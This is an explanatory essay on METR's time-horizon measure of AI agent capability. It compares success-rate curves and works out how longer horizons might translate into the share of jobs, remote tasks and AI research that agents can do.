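# What longer agent task horizons imply for automating labor and AI research

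## Task length, time horizons and jobs

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that it uses to carry out work over many steps. In 2019, the best language models could handle software questions that take a person a couple of seconds. Publicly available agents now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. People cite this growth in arguments about how much paid work AI will take over and whether AI will soon do the research that produces better AI. Both arguments rely largely on a statistic called the *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

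METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of capable AI systems, introduced the statistic in March 2025. Its researcher David Rein explained the motive in episode 47 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from near the bottom to the top within a few years, after which the test can no longer measure progress. Comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 therefore meant comparing results from two different tests, largely by intuition. The time people take to complete a task offered a single scale that runs from seconds to days.

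### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from one second to about 30 hours. The researchers first hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves.

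Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task length, h is the time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of t lowers the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

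Kwa and colleagues also estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, and found it was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. That gap gives a rough value for the slope, b. At 80 percent the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b times the number of doublings between the two lengths must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so b is about 0.6.

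OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, makes a convenient example because its horizon was 110 minutes. With b at 0.6, the curve gives these success rates for tasks of the lengths that Kwa and colleagues list as examples:

| Task | Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
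| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 64% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster | 8 hours | 22% |

These are averages for tasks of that length, and o3's record on any one of them could be quite different.

The formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty, which is only partly true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose by a nearly constant amount per doubling elsewhere. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from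 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This mostly affects comparisons among older models (GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes), since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

### Where the figures stand

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a shorter doubling time of about 131 days since 2023. By May, even the larger set was no longer adequate for measuring the strongest model, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

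The newest figures are in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older seven-month pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tasks are still largely software tasks and that models remain weaker on those that call for judgment.

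Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human task times are part of the problem, because METR treats them as exact even when they are based on a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's older analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

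If an error of that size applied to the newest result, the reported 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is little more than four months of progress. An argument that depends on how fast horizons grow can still hold despite such an error, though one that needs agents to have crossed an exact threshold this year probably can't. ErnestScribbler also lacked the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

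### Common misreadings

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

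The horizon doesn't mark a task length below which an agent is reliable, though people also read it that way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many two-hour tasks, then, the outcome is close to settled before an employer hands the task over, but the employer may not know which outcome to expect.

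Agents can be used only on much shorter tasks when high reliability is required. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. If the slope of 0.6 still held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours and 98 percent of the time on tasks of around 18 minutes. The 18-minute figure is close to guesswork because METR fits the curve with only two parameters, so its estimates at high success rates mostly follow from results in the middle of the curve. Measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would require some 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

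METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, and the most consequential mistake is to treat the horizon as a share of somebody's job. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how some corporate leaders have changed strategy in the belief that AI might come to replace entire departments. An eight-hour horizon represents much less than eight hours of an employee's work, partly because METR times people who are new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes an outsider two hours could therefore take the person who holds the job 7 to 24 minutes.

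The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's follow-up research found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The test tasks also come with full instructions and a definite standard of success, whereas agents do worse when feedback is unclear or when they have to find the information they need.

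### Tasks, jobs and occupations

It helps to distinguish tasks, jobs and occupations when relating test results to employment. A *task* is a piece of work with a recognizable result, such as reconciling a set of accounts. A *job* is the position one person holds with one employer. It includes a set of tasks, along with the work of deciding which to do next and dealing with the people who depend on them. An *occupation* is a category of similar jobs, such as accountant. Agents may take over several of an accountant's tasks and leave the job in place, with the freed hours going to other things, or a firm may regroup the remaining work so that it needs fewer accountants. An agent's time horizon does not predict which will happen.

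Researchers usually link tasks to jobs with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 19,000 tasks sorted by occupation. To estimate how much of the economy a technology could affect, they can judge which tasks it could do and add up the results by occupation. O*NET includes ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it, but not how long it takes, which researchers need to know to apply a time horizon.

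*Automation* here means that the agent does the task with no human rework, while *assistance* means that a person edits or finishes what the agent produced. If a lawyer reads an agent's draft contract and sends it out unchanged, the agent has automated the drafting. If the lawyer has to rewrite two clauses, the agent has assisted. METR's tests measure something closer to automation, since the agent works alone and then passes or fails. They can understate an agent's usefulness, because a run that falls just short counts as a failure even if a person could fix it in minutes. They can also overstate it, because METR found that performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work and not only what an automatic check can detect.

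Automation also does not increase in proportion to the horizon. METR notes that an agent whose horizon has doubled may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix.

The writer Benjamin Todd uses the tidiness of test tasks to explain why agents that could do hour-long tasks had not led to widespread automation of office work. Most valuable work, he says, does not come as well-defined, hour-long tasks. Even getting a shelf put up means choosing a place and a design, hiring someone, agreeing a price and checking the result. Todd expects this to change if agents can complete projects lasting several weeks, because such projects include much of the planning and coordination that shorter tasks leave out. He may be right, but METR's tests offer little direct support for his view. In the January note, METR observes that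 its longer tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration, and that it had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person. METR therefore leaves open whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

AI research is much closer than most work to what METR tests. Rein explained that METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the dangers that most concern it depend on those abilities. A long horizon on such tasks is better evidence about a machine-learning engineer's work than about an accountant's. But Newsroom America notes that even inside OpenAI, models do less well on the tasks employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. If agents could do the research that produces better agents, and those agents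 then did more of it, the result would be *recursive self-improvement*, and horizons might start to grow faster.

What share of working hours, in a job or an economy, goes to tasks that an agent could complete at an acceptable success rate? And is AI research among the next kinds of work that people can hand over to agents?

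## Converting a time horizon into a share of work

To turn a time horizon into a share of someone's working hours, start with a list of the tasks in the job. Estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each task once, and how many hours a week go on it. Then find the agent's chance of success at that length on METR's curve, multiply it by the hours, add up the results and divide by the total:

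Expected share = sum of (weekly hours on a task × P at that task's length) / total weekly hours

Suppose an office job takes 40 hours a week, made up of forty 15-minute tasks, ten 1-hour tasks and two 10-hour tasks. Suppose also that the agent has a 2-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 estimated above from METR's results.

| Task length | Tasks per week | Hours per week | Success rate | Expected hours completed |
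|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 | 10 | 86% | 8.6 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 10 hours | 2 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Whole week | 52 | 40 | | about 19 |

A common shortcut is to count the tasks that are shorter than the horizon, but here that overstates the agent's share of the work. The agent covers 50 of the 52 tasks, or 96 percent, but those tasks take up only 20 of the 40 hours. The full calculation gives about 19 hours, which is close to 20 only because the agent's failures on short tasks happen to nearly cancel out its occasional successes on long ones.

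The job's *delegable share* is the fraction of its hours spent on tasks that the agent could complete at a stated success rate, and it depends heavily on that rate. At 50 percent, the share is half the week. An employer who wants 80 percent can delegate only tasks of up to 24 minutes. In this job, those are the 15-minute tasks, which take up a quarter of the week. At 90 percent, the limit is just under 10 minutes, and this job has no tasks that short.

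Each doubling of the horizon from 4 to 32 hours adds three or four hours to the work the agent would be expected to complete. It would complete about 23 hours of the week with a 4-hour horizon, 27 with an 8-hour horizon, 31 with a 16-hour horizon and 34 with a 32-hour horizon. The shortcut would show no change until the horizon reached 10 hours, when the covered share would jump from half the week to all of it. Forecasts that treat the horizon as a cutoff can therefore make automation look much more sudden than the success curve implies.

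The result is moderately sensitive to errors in the horizon. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter or longer, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the 19 hours would become 14 or 24. The slope matters less. It may well be flatter in ordinary jobs than in software, but halving it changes the total by only half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the 15-minute tasks may be about as hard as half-hour ones. That would lower the agent's total by about another hour.

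A bigger problem with treating the 19 hours as a prediction for one person's job is that the success rates are averages, while an agent's results on any one task are often all or nothing. If the forty 15-minute tasks are one task done forty times, the agent may well complete nearly all ten hours of that work or almost none. The total also leaves out the time someone spends checking which results are good.

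### Timing every remote task

At a 2025 hackathon on the economics of transformative AI, a team of researchers tried to do the first steps of this calculation for the whole US economy. They kept only the *remotable* tasks in O*NET, meaning those a person can do entirely through a computer. They used a classification that Matthew Barnett had made for *Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, OpenAI's GPT-4o classified about 34 percent of tasks as remotable.

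The team then used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate how long a person would need for each task, excluding waiting time. To calibrate it, they estimated a hundred tasks by hand and changed the model and the prompt until the model's estimates were close enough to theirs. About 80 percent of the tasks were estimated at eight hours or less. Few were estimated at more than a week, and only a handful at more than six months.

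The team compared these lengths with METR's trend, in which horizons double every seven months, and forecast that by 2026 agents could complete more than 60 percent of remotable tasks at a 50 percent success rate. They expected the share to exceed 80 percent by 2028 and to reach nearly all by 2030. Their write-up is inconsistent about the 2026 share, though, which another passage gives as nearly 20 percent.

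Horizons grew faster than the team assumed. The longest was about five hours in January 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a figure METR corrected from about 14.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that software forecasts made on January 14 looked much too conservative a month later. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow down again in 2026 or 2027, but Kinniment and colleagues reported an equally fast pace in November.

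If the team's task lengths are right, by February 2026 agents could complete about 80 percent of remotable tasks with a success rate of at least 50 percent. Only 34 percent of tasks are remotable, so this is about 27 percent of all O*NET tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would still fail about four in ten 8-hour tasks. The team also counted tasks rather than hours, and in the invented office job, agents could do 96 percent of the tasks but those took only half of the hours. The estimate that agents could unlock $3.72 trillion of value in the five most remotable occupation groups has the same weakness, because it makes what the team called a simplification and treats 80 percent of the tasks as 80 percent of the value.

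The forecast also applies a horizon measured on software to every kind of remote work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on screen-based computer use than on software. If that gap still held in February, an agent with a 12-hour horizon on software had a horizon of roughly 7 to 18 minutes on screen work. That agent would complete about 29 hours of the invented week if the 12-hour horizon applied to every task, but 5 to 9 hours if every task were screen work.

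The team acknowledged most of this. They presented the forecast as what would happen if performing consistently over many steps were the only remaining obstacle. Agents could therefore reach 8-hour horizons without being able to do most remote work, and slow adoption would not refute the forecast.

Errors in the task lengths are probably less serious, because even a large error mainly shifts the date when the time horizon covers a given share of tasks. Three quarters of tasks take a day or less on the model's low estimates, and six days or less on its high estimates. A sixfold increase in the time horizon is about two and a half doublings, which would take 18 months at the pace the team assumed and about nine months at the pace METR reported in November.

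### Task length and share of the week

A short task can take up more of a worker's time than a long one if it is done often enough. Suppose an administrator answers seven five-minute queries a day and writes a two-hour report every two weeks. Over those two weeks, the queries take almost six hours and the report takes two. The calculation needs each task's length to find the success rate and its share of working time to weight that rate, but the hackathon team had estimated only the length.

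*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working time spent on each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks in 876 occupations. The researchers multiplied the time it takes to do a task once by how often workers do it. The frequencies come from O*NET's surveys, which give workers seven options ranging from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The researchers first asked a language model for the task lengths directly, much as the hackathon team did, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. This suggests that the hackathon team's task lengths may also be too long, which would make its forecast too cautious on that point, although the team did check its model against human estimates.

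Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the easier task of judging which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They used the answers to rank each occupation's tasks, then solved for task lengths that matched the ranking as closely as possible and filled a seven-hour day. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, to compare pairs of tasks. The computed ranking agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did.

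Weighting by time changes which jobs look most exposed to AI, where a task counts as highly exposed if a language model could save more than half the time it takes:

| Occupation | Share of tasks highly exposed | Share of time highly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but spend most of their hours giving massages. Actuaries have many tasks that involve dealing with people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but spend most of the week on analysis and calculation. When the researchers counted time instead of tasks, 11 of the 25 occupations that had looked most exposed dropped off the list. Nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements included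 economists, statisticians and actuaries.

A job can be highly exposed even if only a fairly small share of its work can be delegated to an agent, so an employer couldn't necessarily hand over 89 percent of an actuary's week. A model that cuts a task's time by more than half may still leave a person to do the rest, in which case it assists with the task rather than automating it. Analytical jobs also tend to look exposed because of a few long tasks, which an agent working alone is most likely to fail.

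These lengths also can't be put directly into the success curve, because the workers checked only the order of the tasks, not how many minutes each one takes, and the solution assumes that an occupation's longest and shortest tasks differ as much as the data allow. In 64 percent of occupations, the researchers had to drop part of the ranking to get a solution. They are more confident in the shares of time, which changed little under a different assumption.

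### How finely to divide a job

These estimates all depend on what counts as one task. O*NET lists "conduct research in a particular field of knowledge and publish findings" as a single task, and the hackathon team's model estimated that it takes anywhere from 40 hours to a year. The team calls this a 216-fold range, which is right only if a year means 360 days of 24 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the range is closer to 50-fold.

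How a project is divided into tasks can greatly change the estimate of how much of it an agent can do. On the curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 42 percent chance of completing the 40-hour version of a project and a 2 percent chance of completing the year-long version. If the 40-hour version is divided into forty one-hour steps, the calculation credits the agent with 38 of the 40 hours, because it succeeds at 95 percent of one-hour tasks. But if the project is worthless unless every step is right, and failures are independent, the agent has only an 11 percent chance of completing all forty steps.

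The arithmetic is correct in every case, but which answer is relevant depends on whether the pieces are useful separately and whether someone notices a bad step before the next one builds on it. METR limits this problem in its own tests by choosing tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. The O*NET task list was written to describe occupations, which didn't require such a rule.

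How capable agents look depends partly on how finely researchers divide jobs into tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) uses multi-step tasks tied to an occupation, such as a marketing manager compiling lists that describe a company's products, rather than low-level activities such as "translate information". Its list contains 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, all done on a computer and at least monthly. A list of smaller activities would probably have made the same agents look closer to automating the same jobs.

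In early 2025, Shao and colleagues also asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-level scale from none to continuous. In 45 percent of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership between person and agent. The delegable-share calculation leaves out tasks shared in this way because it counts only work that the agent finishes alone.

An essay that Epoch AI published soon after METR's first results considered the extreme case of dividing up work. Since any long task consists of short ones, an agent that could do every one-second task could in principle automate the entire economy. The essay called this conclusion absurd, because each one-second piece would depend on the context of all the others, and nobody could tell which piece had caused a failure.

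### The smallest-task argument

Jason Hausenloy argues in *Will AI Automate Away Your Job?*, an essay for the magazine Commonplace that ArnoldIT's *AI* (2025) quotes at length, that the smallest self-contained task in a job determines how easily AI can automate the whole job. On this view, call center work is very vulnerable because it consists of 10- to 20-minute tasks done one after another. A chief executive's day also divides into half-hour activities, but each draws on years of experience that a machine can't easily reproduce.

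Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The smallest tasks in the invented office job take 15 minutes, and an agent that did all forty of them perfectly would leave 30 hours of work. Almost every job includes some small, self-contained task, such as booking a room, and an agent's ability to do that task is weak evidence that it could do the rest. The call center example supports a narrower claim, that a job is vulnerable when short, self-contained tasks fill nearly all of its hours.

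That version fits the evidence better, though not perfectly. Customer service representatives were among the occupations that fell out of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' top 25, because tasks that need judgment or personal contact take up more of their time than a count of tasks suggests. But the share of their work that was highly exposed was only slightly lower by time (78 percent) than by number of tasks (83 percent).

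Economists have also explained why automating a job's small tasks may do little at first. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* starts from the fact that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. For example, an accountant who enters figures may spot errors more easily when reviewing them. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks a machine could do, and automating the first few in a cluster of related tasks adds little or no output. Automating the rest adds more because it then becomes worthwhile to hand over the whole cluster.

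In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economics writer aleximas comes closer to Hausenloy's conclusion, but with a different argument. Bringing AI into an organization is expensive, so a firm has more reason to do it when it can automate a whole job, which is easier if the job has few tasks. On this argument, the number of different tasks matters as well as their length. A call center worker who handles one kind of query is more at risk than an office manager with thirty short duties, even if an agent succeeds equally often at both sets of tasks.

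EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare very differently, depending on whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. The tasks left to people may also become more valuable if those tasks determine the quality of the service. An average such as 19 hours out of 40 doesn't show how exposure is distributed or how valuable the remaining tasks are.

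### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long tasks

When METR published its first results, the best agents had time horizons of about an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Epoch AI's essay gave three reasons for this: horizons differ between kinds of work, real tasks often need high reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from their context.

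Time horizons differ between kinds of work. In an example the essay borrows from Tamay Besiroglu, someone who had measured time horizons on chess would have concluded that computers in the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. An AI system could also have an hour-long horizon on software and still fail most two-minute tasks of another kind. In OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds, people succeeded about 73 percent of the time and the best AI system of the day only a little over 40 percent.

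METR's one-hour horizon fell to about 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, and Epoch AI extended the same curve to 99 percent and got less than a minute. The results of METR's human testers are a poor guide to how often employees fail at their own work. The testers succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, but many of their failures happened because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or had a financial reason to give up early.

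Horizons have since grown long enough that unreliability alone no longer looks like a good reason why an agent couldn't answer routine email. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the horizon at 99 percent success is about a hundredth of the horizon at 50 percent, so a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent would imply about 16 minutes at 99 percent, long enough for most emails. This estimate extrapolates from software tasks and is shaky at such a high success rate.

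Tasks are still hard to separate from their surroundings, however, and a longer time horizon does not give an agent the information it needs about those surroundings. The essay goes through several real emails. To answer one about a possible job, an agent would have to know whether the recipient was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving an agent access to a calendar is easy, but recording everything people say to each other in person would raise serious privacy problems.

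The missing context also changes the task lengths used in the calculation, because METR's horizons are based on the time an outsider needs. If outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular worker in the invented office job, as they did on METR's code, each task would count as that much longer. An agent with a 2-hour horizon would then complete 5 to 10 hours of the week's work instead of 19, and one with a 27-hour horizon would complete 17 to 25 hours instead of about 33. The 5-to-18 range comes from a single organization's software and could be wider or narrower in other jobs.

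## How success falls with task length in ordinary jobs

The slope of the success curve barely affects the estimate that an agent would complete 19 hours of the invented office job. But it strongly affects how much of the job an agent can do at the success rate an employer requires, and how suddenly that amount changes when a better model comes out. Researchers disagree widely about how steep the slope is. Some expect success to collapse once tasks are much longer than the agent's horizon, while others find that it barely falls.

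### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a very steep decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. The agent has to get through all of those minutes, so the chances multiply and success falls exponentially:

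S = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S is the success rate, t and h are again the task length and the time horizon, and h works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and it has about a 0.1 percent chance of finishing a task ten times as long as its horizon. Only the total time matters, so the chance of finishing an hour's work is the same whether it counts as one task or as six ten-minute steps that must all succeed.

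On this model, an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long as its horizon, a gap of about six doublings. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50 percent. At the latest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

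Ord's curve fit METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It did not fit the results of the people METR tested, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would give about 6 percent at 12 hours, but the formula gives 0.4 percent, so the mismatch is larger than he reported. People may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, but the same pattern could also appear if the people tested differed in ability.

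Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve, S = 0.5^((t/h)^k). This is Ord's original model when k is 1, but when k is less than 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

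| Task length | Constant failure rate | Hamilton's curve, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

A person with the same horizon as the agent would succeed about 20 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long as that horizon. Hamilton's curve and the logistic curve fit METR's data almost equally well, but they differ on very short tasks. Hamilton's curve gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and Ord concludes that nobody really knows what that horizon is.

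### A flatter curve from workers' ratings

All of these curves come from METR's tests. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured the decline on a much wider range of work. The researchers started with O\*NET and used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. About 63 percent of tasks passed. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each of these tasks. The examples were about 150 words long, contained all the necessary information and called for a written answer.

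The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They then gathered more than 60,000 ratings from people with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each person read five answers to the same example, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a worker. The median estimate was 2.75 hours.

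The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use as is, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. A score of 7 or more is therefore close to automation as defined here, and 60 percent of answers reached it.

The success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length reduced the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.27, which takes a 60 percent success rate down to about 53 percent. On METR's logistic curve, where the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a tenfold increase takes the same rate down to 17 percent.

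Newer models did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. The slope of the success curve barely changed, from 0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 to 0.28 for those from 2025. By contrast, larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

### What a horizon means on a flat curve

The formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the scores of 7 or more is:

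P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T)))

The paper doesn't state the unit of T, the task length, but the formula reproduces its results when T is in minutes rather than hours. For the median task, which is 165 minutes long, the formula gives a success rate of 60 percent, the same as the overall rate. If T were in hours (2.75), it would give 71 percent.

The 50 percent horizon is the length at which 0.27 log₁₀ T equals 1.02, or about 6,000 minutes. That is 100 hours, far longer than the horizon METR measured for any model of that period. But the result depends almost entirely on how good the work has to be:

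| Score required | Answers that reached it | Drop in log-odds per tenfold length | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (just good enough) | 60% | 0.27 | 100 hours |
| 8 (average worker) | 50% | 0.26 | 2.6 hours |
| 9 (better than average) | 27% | 0.21 | 0.2 seconds |

The last figure is meaningless as a task length, since the shortest tasks in the survey took just under a minute. It arises because the line is nearly flat, so a small shift up or down greatly changes where it crosses the 50 percent mark. Raising the success rate from 60 to about 62 percent would more than double the 100-hour horizon. On METR's steeper curve, the same change in log-odds would lengthen the horizon by only about 12 percent.

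A flat curve also makes the share of work an employer can delegate very sensitive to the success rate they require. In the invented office job, the formula gives success rates of 67 percent on the 15-minute tasks, 63 percent on the 1-hour tasks and 57 percent on the 10-hour tasks, so the models would be expected to complete about 24 of the 40 hours of work. An employer who accepts 50 percent could delegate the entire week, one who requires 60 percent could delegate half of it, and one who requires 70 percent could delegate nothing. If ordinary work follows this curve, an agent's success rate is much more informative than the length of the tasks it can do.

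### Sudden loss or gradual improvement

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves" and the flat one "rising tides". If success drops sharply near the horizon, AI fails at nearly all tasks well beyond it. After the horizon doubles a few times, AI succeeds at most of them, and a whole class of tasks may be automated within a year or two. If the curve is flat, AI is already usable for some of the long tasks and improves at long and short ones together.

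The table below shows how the curves differ over 14 months, the time four doublings take at METR's latest pace. In the first two, the horizon grows from 2 to 32 hours. The third follows the yearly improvement that Mertens and colleagues measured for leading models, starting in the second quarter of 2024.

| Curve | 15-minute tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 92% to 99% | 3% to 81% |
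| METR's logistic curve | 86% to 99% | 20% to 73% |
| MIT survey | 65% to 76% | 54% to 65% |

On the steep curves, someone who does 10-hour tasks has little warning, because AI's early failures make the work look safe. On the flat curve, the same person can see the change coming for years, but moving to longer or more complicated written work offers little protection. For workers who do short tasks, the steep curves mean that AI can do their work almost perfectly within 14 months, while on the flat curve about a quarter of its answers still need editing or replacing.

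Models can improve quickly even when the curve is flat. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 success rates on most of the tasks in their survey will be 88 to 97 percent, depending on length, or 85 to 96 percent for work of average quality. Even then, an employer who needed 99 percent reliability could delegate few of these tasks without checking the results.

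They consider the projection an upper bound because it assumes that past growth continues, and they expect computing power and better algorithms to become harder to obtain. But the newest model they studied dates from August 2025, and METR has since reported faster growth in time horizons. The projection could turn out to be too low if the tasks in the survey follow the same course.

On the MIT curve, success at any given task length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, but the task length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is because the curve is flat. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the success rate corresponds to a large increase in length. Comparing this doubling time with METR's 3.6 months can therefore mislead, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in the success rate.

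### Why the curves differ

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the difference in slope. One is that METR's tests include tasks of a few seconds, which nearly every model gets right, while O\*NET has nothing comparable. But when they reanalyzed METR's data without the shortest tasks, the drop in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length only went from 1.08 to 0.99. Both figures are lower than the slope used here, which is 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. This may be because the reanalysis fitted one curve to weak and strong models together. Pooling models doesn't explain the flat MIT curve, though, because most of the 41 models have flat curves individually.

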